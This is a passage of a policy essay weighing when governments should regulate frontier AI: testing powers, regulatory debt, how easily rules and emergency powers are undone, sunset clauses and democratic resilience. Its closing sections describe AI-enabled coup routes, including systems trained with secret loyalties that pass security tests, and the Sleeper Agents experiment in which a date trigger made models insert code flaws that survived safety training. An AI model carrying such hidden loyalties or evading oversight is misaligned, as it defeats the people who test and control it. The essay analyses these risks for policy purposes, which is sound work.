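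A British statute might not have helped. The obvious way to enforce a testing duty is to make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but if Anthropic's explanation is right, it was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. Parliament could demand the model anyway, but the company and most of its staff and computers are in a country whose government had asked it not to comply. The committee recognises that most developers of leading models are outside British jurisdiction. A testing power would still help with models that companies want to sell to British customers, which include most of the models that could harm those customers through ordinary use.

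Parliament's human rights committee wants it to create a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law, this regulator could pause dangerous training, block a model's release and suspend services, while AISI supplied the technical evidence and ministers decided which risks were acceptable. Mondaq reports that the committee would also give AISI a statutory basis. Companies may be franker with AISI's testers if a separate body holds the power to punish. But the regulator would depend on AISI's expertise and have to act quickly on AISI's findings.

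### Brittle rules and captured ones

Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They call statutes "sticky" because once a law is in force, companies organise their business around it and a compliance industry grows up to serve it, and both resist change even if the law is bad. Mistakes made in a large market can also spread beyond it. California's furniture flammability rule became in effect a national standard, and people found out only later that the flame retardants it encouraged could be toxic.

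They make the same complaint about thresholds based on computing power. Lawmakers meant these to catch only the largest models, but as computing gets cheaper, ordinary models exceed them too, so a fixed threshold could end up regulating many harmless models. It could also miss some dangerous ones, because more efficient training lets them stay below it.

The essay gives examples of bad early rules, but it has no count of how often early rules fail and no comparison with the results of waiting. It also leaves out seat belts and drug trials. The essay makes it plausible that hasty technical statutes age badly, but it does not establish that delay is usually the smaller mistake.

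A separate danger is capture, in which a company gets lawmakers to write or enforce a rule in the company's own interest. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set such strict conditions for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Mondaq quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as warning that AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law could appear to be "moat digging", or making it harder for new rivals to enter the market.

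Haste does not explain these cases, however. The bill by Sanders and Casar is extremely hasty, yet no AI company would have written it. Long consultations also give lobbyists more time, and established agencies can end up serving the industries they oversee.

Institution-builders have a better version of the claim, based on expertise instead of speed. Legislators who cannot draft a technical law themselves depend on whoever can. They depended on Anthropic in Washington and on ControlAI, with its bill to ban superintelligence, in Westminster. A legislature with its own experts could use such drafts without depending on them.

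The same problem affects a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA functions only because it is supported by nearly a century of securities law and a federal agency that oversees and approves its work. An AI body without such an agency would lack that support. The campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with it.

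#### Courts, and regulators that learn

Since Dickinson and Frazier expect little from statutes, they would rely mainly on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. If a carelessly designed chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood about someone, a court can apply existing defamation law. Standards such as "reasonable care" adapt to new technology, and lawsuits bring out facts that legislators could not have predicted.

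Courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm, though, and no court order can bring back the dead or recall published model weights. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is locking in mistakes. Their reply is persuasive for defamation, where damages can repair much of the loss, but not for the irreversible harms behind the case for fast action.

For new and systemic risks, they accept temporary statutes, provided lawmakers include a sunrise clause. Such a clause delays a law until some condition is met, for example until the agency has staff who can evaluate what companies send it. This writes premise 1 into the law. But whoever controls the agency's budget could keep the law from ever taking effect by not paying for the staff.

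In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich start from similar doubts but reach a different conclusion. They recall that when steam trains were new, regulators worried that passengers would run out of air above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the boilers, which exploded. AI regulators could easily make the same kind of mistake. But waiting until the dangers are clear is like letting pollution run its course before cleaning up, because society changes in the meantime.

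They reject the choice between bad rules and no rules, since it assumes that governments get only one attempt. A government can pass a rule, watch what happens and amend it. They want regulators to collect evidence throughout the life of a rule and to keep improving how they learn from it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests doing this by having agencies review their arrangements every three or six months and decide in advance which incidents or capabilities would trigger tighter controls. Xavier acknowledges that the scheme is untested.

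Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that governments tend to leave rules alone once they have them. Dickinson and Frazier describe nearly the same tendency as stickiness. The two pairs disagree about whether it can be changed. If it can, governments can revise an imperfect early rule later, and premise 3 gives little reason to wait. If it cannot, the first version has to be good, and a government that lacks expertise should keep it short and simple.

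### Harms that build up over years

Premise 4 has the most support. The World Internet Conference report finds that the effects of AI on employment and education are accumulating gradually, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for such harms. No single order could deal with them. To find out whether AI tutors were weakening pupils' reading, for example, a ministry would need a lasting institution that could test the same schools with the same methods for years, under several governments.

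The obvious objection is that we can't learn anything about fast harms from slow ones. The same report recommends that where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down. A country can face both kinds of harm at once. Premise 4 therefore shows that governments need permanent oversight, but it gives them no reason to postpone limits on a model that might help someone make a weapon.

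Some institution-builders reply that permanent defences also work against sudden harms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should prioritise resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because that policy fails badly once anyone else obtains the technology. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would leave time to build defences.

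Resilience reduces the number of irreversible harms but does not remove the worst of them. An emergency in October 2026 helps illustrate the difference. AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut sites down to protect them from hackers, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An organisation that can take its website offline for a day, repair it and carry on is resilient, and it doesn't need to know in advance which model will find the next flaw. But hospitals cannot close in the same way, and recovery planning cannot bring back people who die in an epidemic.

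Resilience also requires somebody to know where the weak points are. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose that governments adopt policies designed to generate evidence. Developers would test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, public bodies would monitor harm after deployment, and the law would protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith. Casper and colleagues, who argue against delay, favour similar disclosure rules. A duty to report incidents serves both sides because it binds companies soon, costs them little and gives a young agency information to learn from.

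Gathering evidence, however, does not give anyone the power to act on it. AISI has produced a great deal of evidence since 2023, but Britain still has no law that would let anyone use it to stop a model.

### Regulatory debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham needed to explain to his boss why his team kept rewriting code that already worked. He compared the team's earlier shortcuts to a debt. Messy code can be worth accepting to get a working product sooner, but each new feature then takes more work to add. That extra work is the interest on the debt, and eventually it takes up all of the team's time.

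Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the idea to law. A government builds up regulatory debt when it governs a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries. In June, for example, officials used export law to impose controls on Anthropic in response to a jailbreak. State laws that make frontier developers publish safety plans add another layer of rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that any one of these measures may be better than nothing, but they think each adds to the debt that Congress will have to clear. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. The agency would also cover the markets that AI depends on, such as cloud computing and search.

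Their main evidence is the history of American privacy law. In 1973 a government committee recommended that nobody should keep secret databases and that people should be able to see and correct their own records. The next year Congress made these principles law, but only for federal agencies. After that it passed narrow laws in response to individual scandals. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records because a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet allowed companies to collect personal data on an enormous scale, no general law restricted them.

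This history supports premise 5 if the narrow laws relieved the pressure for a broad one. But it is equally possible that Congress would have passed nothing at all without the video law, since distrust of regulation was spreading through Washington from the late 1970s, as Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves describe. The history also weakens the case for patience, because legislators had decades to write a careful privacy law, with nobody rushing them, and did not. Speaker Johnson's claim that Congress cannot rush AI legislation is less persuasive because he did not keep the House in session to work on it.

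Cunningham's comparison does not favour waiting either. He thought some debt was reasonable if the team repaid it. A government could likewise set a rough limit this year and a date for replacing it.

Premise 5 also assumes that the amount of effort governments can make is fixed. Alarm can increase it, and in the UK this led to more institution-building. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from AISI, he took charge of the issue personally, and 10 Downing Street announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The government had already promised AISI a further £120 million in October, amid concern about security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic,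 AFP reports.

Expert staff are harder to find than money, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against spreading them across too much work. If ministers sent those scientists to design an emergency licensing scheme, they would not be available to test the next model. Premise 5 is fairly strong when applied to this small group of experts, but weak when applied to public money and political attention, which can grow.

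### When to build and when to act

The weight this argument deserves depends on how far away the danger is. Ord explained why in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He was advising researchers and campaigners, not governments, but the five effects he describes apply to regulation too.

The first, nearsightedness, is a reason to delay work. The further off a danger is, the less clearly people can predict its form, so they may spend years on the wrong problem. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. In regulation, nearsightedness is an argument against writing detailed technical rules for systems that nobody has built.

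The other four effects are reasons to start some work early. Course setting, or choosing a better direction, brings more benefit the sooner it happens. For example, Britain could have chosen mandatory testing in 2023, before AISI had built all its working methods around goodwill.

Self-improvement means gaining abilities that last and need little upkeep. A legal power to demand access to models fits this definition well. Skill in testing models fits it less well, because they change quickly. The Commons committee says that Britain must "constantly refresh" its capabilities, and an agency that trained its staff ten years too early would have to train them again.

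Growth means using work now to get more work done later. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. A regulator grows in a similar way when experienced testers train new ones, or when ten countries copy it. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. An agency that hired hundreds of people from the industry in a year would run the same risk.

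Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another. For example, a legislature has to create an agency, then the agency's head has to hire testers, and the testers have to develop reliable methods before the agency can base rules on them. Extra money does little to shorten this sequence. Ord was least sure of this effect, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

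Ord concluded that people should first work on direction, ability and growth, and turn to specific dangers later. But he assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, because surveys of experts at the time gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. A simple invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an agency has T years before a danger arrives. It spends the first s years building its abilities and the rest on direct protection, and each year of building adds half of its original productivity. Its total protective work is then

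(T − s) × (1 + 0.5s)

which is greatest when s = (T − 2)/2, or when s is zero if T is two years or less.

| Years until the danger | Best time to spend building | Protective work with building | Protective work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 years | 128 | 30 |
| 10 | 4 years | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.1 | 3 |
| 2 | None | 2 | 2 |

With 30 years to go, an agency that builds first does more than four times as much good. With three years the gain is trivial, and with two there is none. The two-year threshold depends on the assumed rate of improvement, but any rate produces a threshold. In September, Amodei worried about a swarm of agents taking over the internet within the next 6 to 12 months. Damage to schools could take decades to develop. Ord's reasoning therefore favours building institutions first to address damage to schools, but direct limits to address the swarm, even in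 the same country and year.

Nobody knows T, but overestimating it is worse than underestimating it. If an agency plans for 30 years and the danger arrives after 10, it is still in its building phase and has done no protective work. If it plans for 10 years and has 30, it does 78 units of work, 39 per cent less than under the best plan. A government unsure of the date should therefore lean towards the earlier one.

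Real agencies can partly combine building an institution with protecting people, though the example makes the two compete for the same years. AISI learned to test frontier models by testing them. Ord himself allowed for some early direct work where it would show people what to concentrate on or attract others to help. An agency that enforced a narrow limit from its first month would give people a little protection immediately, and its staff would learn which parts of the limit were wrong.

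## How easily rules and emergency powers are undone

Both positions on timing depend on how long rules last. Dickinson and Frazier fear that a hasty statute will become difficult to change and outlast its purpose. Others fear that the next government will revoke a hasty order, leaving nothing in place when the danger arrives. If early rules are easy to undo, mistakes do little lasting damage, but good rules may not last long enough to protect anyone.

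### From company policy to statute

The table ranks the main instruments from the easiest to undo to the hardest, using American law.

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | What has happened with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company rewrites it | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 |
| Voluntary accord | A signatory stops complying | Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026 |
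| Executive order | The president signs another order | Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order within 15 months |
| Licence requirement for one company | The department sends another letter | The Commerce Department lifted the June 2026 controls after 18 days |
| Agency rule | The agency usually has to issue a new rule | The Commerce Department abandoned a chip export rule after four months |
| Treaty | The president gives notice, often months ahead | No treaty limits frontier AI |
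| Statute | Both chambers and the president agree, or Congress overrides a veto | Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 |

A company can change its own safety policy whenever it wants. Twelve frontier developers published safety frameworks in 2025, and a column in The Progressive objected that the public had no say in them. Anthropic's policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, under the version it adopted in February 2026. In June Anthropic was again calling for a global pause, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The two positions are consistent, since a company may be willing to pause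 only if its rivals do. But the old pledge mattered most when rivals were close, and the new policy allows Anthropic to continue development in that situation.

The White House accord is not much firmer. In the one-page document, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could weaken its checks without visibly leaving the accord. On 3 December the signatories also promised to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA, but these are internal standards.

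An executive order has legal force, but the next president can revoke it in a day. Biden signed his AI order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Trump issued his own three days later, according to ISACA. It directed officials to find actions taken under Biden's order and "suspend, revise or rescind" any that conflicted with the new policy, according to Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In*. Bloomberg Government notes that Biden's order had been the basis for many policies, guidelines and regulations in 2024. Trump's orders therefore put a year of work by many agencies in doubt, though some of it survived, including the US AI Safety Institute, for example, which continued under other names.

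Agency rules are harder to repeal, at least formally. An agency usually has to go through drafting and public comment again, and give reasons that a court will accept. But it can stop enforcing a rule much sooner. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips, two days before companies had to comply. *Administrative States*, an article on presidential control of agencies, observes that when presidents drive agency policy in a polarised age, their successors readily reverse it.

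Treaties are less durable than the difficulty of joining them suggests. Two thirds of the Senate must consent for the United States to ratify one, but presidents claim the power to leave without asking the Senate. In 2019 the United States left a treaty with Russia that had banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles for three decades, six months after giving notice. A later president who wanted to restore it would have had to persuade Russia to agree again. An AI treaty could end just as quickly and be just as hard to restore.

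A statute is the hardest to undo because repealing it takes as many votes as passing it. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January, four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and 11 short of the number needed to override a veto. That shortfall makes a new AI law unlikely, and it would also make an existing one hard to repeal.

A president cannot repeal a state's statute either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that he had no authority to eliminate them. Lawsuits can still pressure a state. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had ruled on suits from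 xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the replacement, which relies on notices to the public, removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The European Union has also delayed part of its AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponement took about eight months to become law, compared with more than three years for the Act itself.

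Dickinson and Frazier may still be right that statutes become hard to undo, but their explanation depends on companies having already reorganised their business around the law. Before that happens, every company can save money by getting the law weakened or delayed. Afterwards the cost of complying is sunk, and a company that has paid it may want new rivals to pay it too. A hasty statute is therefore easiest to correct between its passage and its first deadline, though lobbyists can use the same period to weaken a good one.

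### Presidential regulation

Much of American AI policy since 2023 has come directly from the White House. Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, treat this as a distinct way of governing the economy. Presidents have long told agencies how to use the powers Congress gave the agencies. In presidential regulation, presidents use their own constitutional or statutory powers to regulate in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. One of the paper's examples is Biden's AI order, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

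Presidents have good reasons to prefer this method. Courts review presidents' decisions less closely than agencies' decisions, especially when foreign affairs are involved. Presidents also don't have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires that process for agency rules.

Meyer and Sitaraman think presidential regulation will spread for four reasons. Polarisation has gridlocked Congress, and lawyers on the left and right have come to favour broad theories of presidential power. The Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend, but courts still defer to presidents on foreign affairs, which are hard to separate from domestic policy. Richard Murphy, in a review for Jotwell (2025), suspects the main cause is Congress's declining interest and capacity. If he is right, an election will not necessarily change much.

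Meyer and Sitaraman argue that the resulting regulation is less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Legislation is a compromise among representatives from all over the country, and agencies must let the people affected take part, whereas a president can choose which experts and interest groups to hear. Defenders reply that the president is the one official the whole country elects, but an election every four years gives voters little say over a particular order. Regulation that a president makes alone is less stable because the next president can undo it the same way.

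In 2026 the Trump administration reversed itself repeatedly within about six weeks. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed an order on AI oversight on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed the ceremony for a similar one. The new order ruled out mandatory licences. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that ten days later the Commerce Department put Anthropic's two models under export controls, which critics thought amounted to a licensing regime. On 26 June the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls.

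Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Chatham House argues that cutting off allies weakens the shared evidence and cooperation that countries would need in a crisis caused by AI.

The June controls do not strictly fit the definition of presidential regulation, because a department imposed them under export law. But they closely resemble it, and Ramzanali and Lenhart apply Meyer and Sitaraman's criticism to them. The Commerce Department can use a letter to warn a single company about where its exports may end up, as it did with Nvidia in 2025, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw its model even though it had previewed the model for the government before release and had worked with officials to reduce the risks.

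A commentary from the Cato Institute faults the government for neglecting the rule of law, which requires that people can know the rules and adjust their conduct in advance, and that officials act only where they have clear authority. Anthropic could not have met a standard that nobody had published. The government was no clearer when it ended the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). That tells the next developer almost nothing about how to avoid the same treatment.

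So far, hasty limits on AI companies have been much more likely to be undone than to become entrenched. The evidence covers only a few years, and reversals get news coverage that rules staying in force do not. But there is also reason to expect this pattern, because such limits have rich opponents who know exactly what the limits cost them, while the people they protect are scattered and may never know they were helped.

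Powers that governments take for themselves are different, because the officials who benefit from them often decide whether to give them up. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic but kept the power to impose such controls on Anthropic or anyone else.

### What happens after governments declare emergencies

If officials expected an AI disaster within weeks, they might want to declare an emergency. Emergency powers let a government bypass ordinary procedure during a declared crisis, and nine out of ten national constitutions provide for them. In the United States, many statutes also let the president declare an emergency with very little court review. No comparative study covers an AI emergency, but several examine what governments have done with such powers in other crises.

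Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested whether emergency powers help governments cope with natural disasters. They found that, allowing for the severity of the disaster, more people died where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency. This surprised them, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. They also found that emergencies did more damage to basic human rights where governments could declare them more easily.

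The study compares countries, so it can't prove that the powers caused the deaths. A country with poor hospitals and weak courts may lose more people in an earthquake and also be more likely to give its leaders sweeping powers. Earlier findings conflict on whether written limits help. Davenport found in 1996 that governments whose constitutions provided for emergencies were less willing to use repression. Keith and Poe found in 2004 that countries whose constitutions placed tighter limits on the executive had more human rights abuses, possibly because countries with a history of abuse are more likely to adopt such limits.

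Governments appear to pay some attention to constitutional limits on emergency powers. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that constitutional provisions affect when governments declare emergencies, and that even military governments that came to power in a coup seem to be constrained by them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and found 115 (about 13 per cent) unlawful, with autocracies breaking the rules more often. A government can break them by declaring an emergency without grounds, exceeding its powers during one, or keeping it going too long. Some of the lawful declarations may still have been unwise or harmful, since a permissive constitution can allow a bad emergency.

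The research most relevant to the fear of permanence is Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Both figures are relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies would have declined without an emergency, they imply that 6 or 7 would decline with one.

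Lührmann and Rooney explain in Good Authority that they accounted for economic development and inequality. But they could not fully separate the effect of an emergency from the intentions of the leader who declared it. A leader who already wants to dismantle a democracy is more likely to declare an emergency and then abuse it, so an emergency may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as something that makes it worse.

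Hungary's 2020 emergency shows why an end date for emergency powers matters. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes how, on 30 March, parliament let Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, rule by decree indefinitely because of COVID-19. The same law allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some reporting about the disease. Parliament ended that emergency in June, and the government declared another in November.

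Even an emergency that ends on time can have permanent results. In 2018 and 2019 the Indian government used emergency measures, followed by a constitutional change, to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The region did not regain its autonomy when the emergency measures ended.

These studies apply only partly to AI. The powers they cover often let governments censor newspapers, ban protests or detain people. An order that stops one company's training run does none of this, and a leader could not easily use it to silence an opposition party. The findings apply much better to a broad AI emergency law that lets officials seize models, read users' conversations or decide which companies can operate.

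A government can use even narrow powers over AI companies to act on a grievance. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that label, and the two sides went to court. On 5 June a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House notes that some experts see the directive as a response to the dispute. A week later the government imposed the export controls. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused them, but a government that can stop a company's main product by letter, without publishing its reasons, will find it hard to prove that a grievance played no part.

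The danger from AI also differs from the disasters in Bjørnskov and Voigt's study because it has no obvious end. After a flood recedes, officials who keep their emergency powers have to explain why. The danger from AI could last for decades, and every new model would give the government a plausible reason to renew its powers. In this respect, an AI emergency would be more like the campaign against terrorism after 2001.

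### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend such clauses for AI laws because they reverse the burden of proof. Supporters have to find the votes to keep a law, and ideally show that it works, whereas normally critics have to find the votes to repeal it.

The best-known American test of expiry dates on emergency powers is the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, six weeks after the 11 September attacks. The act gave investigators much wider surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, then extended them repeatedly between 2009 and 2011.

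One of the two provisions let investigators demand business records. The government used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked secret documents. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress could not agree in time and it lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. The provision lapsed again in March 2020 because the two chambers could not agree on another extension.

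The expiry dates gave Congress regular chances to reconsider the powers, but they did not give the public the information it needed to judge them, and for over a decade the dates changed little. Once the public knew what the government was doing, critics who could not have repealed the powers could refuse to renew them until the law changed.

This history is one case, and surveillance differs from AI regulation in who benefits. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep their powers and could cite secret evidence for them. AI companies would usually want limits on their products to lapse, so those limits are less likely to be routinely renewed than government powers are. A power to inspect or seize models would be much closer to the PATRIOT Act.

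An expiry date restrains a president only if someone else has to approve the extension. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and presidents were still extending it 45 years later. Meyer has suggested that extraordinary tariffs expire automatically after 90 or 180 days, according to Duke Law (2026), but this stricter limit would also depend on who could extend them.

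Laws can also lapse while the danger they address remains. From 2007 a federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks from terrorists. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and its legal authority ran out on 28 July. Inspectors lost their power to enforce the plants' security plans, although nobody had decided that the plants were safe.

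A short expiry period gives a legislature more chances to correct a rule, but also makes the rule more likely to lapse by accident. Suppose a rule has a 90 per cent chance of being renewed each time it expires, whatever its merits. If it expires every two years, it must be renewed four times to last a decade, and the chance of that is about 66 per cent. If it expires every five years, it must be renewed only once, and the chance is 90 per cent.

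A harmful rule would have the same 66 per cent chance of lasting the decade under the shorter period. A sunset clause improves the law only if good rules are more likely to survive than bad ones, and legislators need evidence to tell them apart. Dickinson and Frazier therefore want statutes to require a review of their own results and to specify in advance who will conduct it, what the reviewers will measure and which findings will lead to revision. They warn that a badly designed review becomes "mere bureaucratic pageantry", and they doubt that American legislators will do this work, because revising a law can look like backtracking.

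In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a renewal, so a sunset clause lets a minority end a rule that it could not have repealed. If a rule about bias in loan decisions lapsed for a few weeks, the damage might be limited, because regulators could later order banks to review the decisions they made in that time. If a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models lapsed, the effects could be permanent, because a developer could post the weights before Congress renewed the rule.

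## Whether AI could damage democratic institutions for good

Every way of undoing a bad rule depends on an institution that still functions. A sunset clause works only if legislators are free to refuse a renewal, and a lawsuit works only if officials obey the judge. If AI damaged these institutions beyond repair, people would also lose the means to repair many other harms.

### What makes institutions stable

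Institutional stability has three parts. Continuity means officials follow known rules from one year to the next and change them only by an accepted procedure. Restraint means people in power obey limits they would rather ignore, such as court orders and lost elections. Correction is the capacity to notice a mistake, remove whoever made it if necessary, and change course.

A country can have some continuity, restraint on those in power or ability to correct mistakes without having all three. A family dictatorship may keep the same rules for 50 years without restraining anyone in the family. Countries whose governments fall every year have less continuity, but they may still correct their mistakes. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) call the ability to evolve within a framework of rules the "real superpower" of institutions.

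The ability to correct mistakes matters most for irreversibility because it determines how long other damage lasts. Suppose a government adopts a harmful policy, such as censorship or making schools dependent on AI, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that voters, courts or legislators end it. The policy will last ten years on average. If AI weakened the opposition until the chance was 1 per cent, the same policy would last a century on average. At zero it would never end, and a harm that people could have undone would have become irreversible.

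### How often democracies recover

Declining democracies often recover. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025), in *When Autocratization Is Reversed*, looked for "U-turns", in which a country becomes less democratic and then, soon afterwards, more democratic again. Using yearly expert ratings of the world's political institutions from the V-Dem project, they found 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023. About 52 per cent of all episodes of decline became U-turns, rising to 73 per cent for the last 30 years. In 90 per cent of U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy, so slightly under half of all declines (0.52 × 0.9, or 47 per cent) ended in a full recovery of this kind.

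These odds also cover dictatorships that became harsher and then relented, so they are not the odds for a declining democracy alone. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr also argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most countries that seem to recover fail to sustain the recovery. Still, the record shows that a democracy in decline is not normally lost for good.

Whether the record is a guide to a future with advanced AI depends on why these countries recovered. In 2023, V-Dem's researchers examined eight recent recoveries and pointed to mass protest, courts and legislatures that checked the executive, an opposition united with civil society, elections that changed the government, and support from abroad. Nearly all of these work only if large numbers of people can organise and the people a ruler relies on can refuse to help.

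In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens gathered outside, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within about three hours 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. It found that the citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police had made the vote possible, so troops who obeyed instantly might have prevented it.

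### Seizing power without accomplices

A person who seizes power today needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could do this work instead. A head of government might first automate much of the army and civil service for ordinary reasons, such as cost or military competition. If the systems obeyed that leader personally, and not the law, the leader could then order them to ignore an election, and the soldiers and officials who might have refused would no longer hold the jobs that let them block the order.

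Suppose a coup needs 50 commanders, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 comply is about 8 per cent. If AI replaces 40 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all comply is about 60 per cent. These figures are not a forecast, because real officers watch one another before choosing a side, and a coup can survive some refusals.

Davidson and colleagues describe two other routes. The head of an AI project could train systems with a secret loyalty. These systems could pass the army's security tests, then turn against the government after it deploys them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, and use it to gain power until a coup is easy. Neither route requires the plotters to hold high office at the start.

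Nobody has carried out a coup like this, and no army can yet replace most of its people with AI. But *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated one part of the secret-loyalty route. The researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023, but to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A model that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that secretly serves its maker, but the experiment shows that passing safety training does not prove that a model is loyal.

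A would-be dictator needs people's help to replace people with AI. Engineers must build the systems, officers must accept them, and legislators must fund them, and all of them can object while their cooperation is still needed. Automation could even make coups harder, because a system built to refuse unlawful orders would not fire on a crowd, as a frightened conscript might. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to stage coups, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. The danger therefore depends heavily on choices people make before deployment. It is greatest if they make those choices in secret or during a war, when few outsiders can check whom the systems obey.

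### Governments that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose control without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people to function. This dependence is visible in elections and consumer choice, but states also depend less visibly on taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a healthy, educated workforce, which gives even autocrats a reason to avoid treating people too badly.

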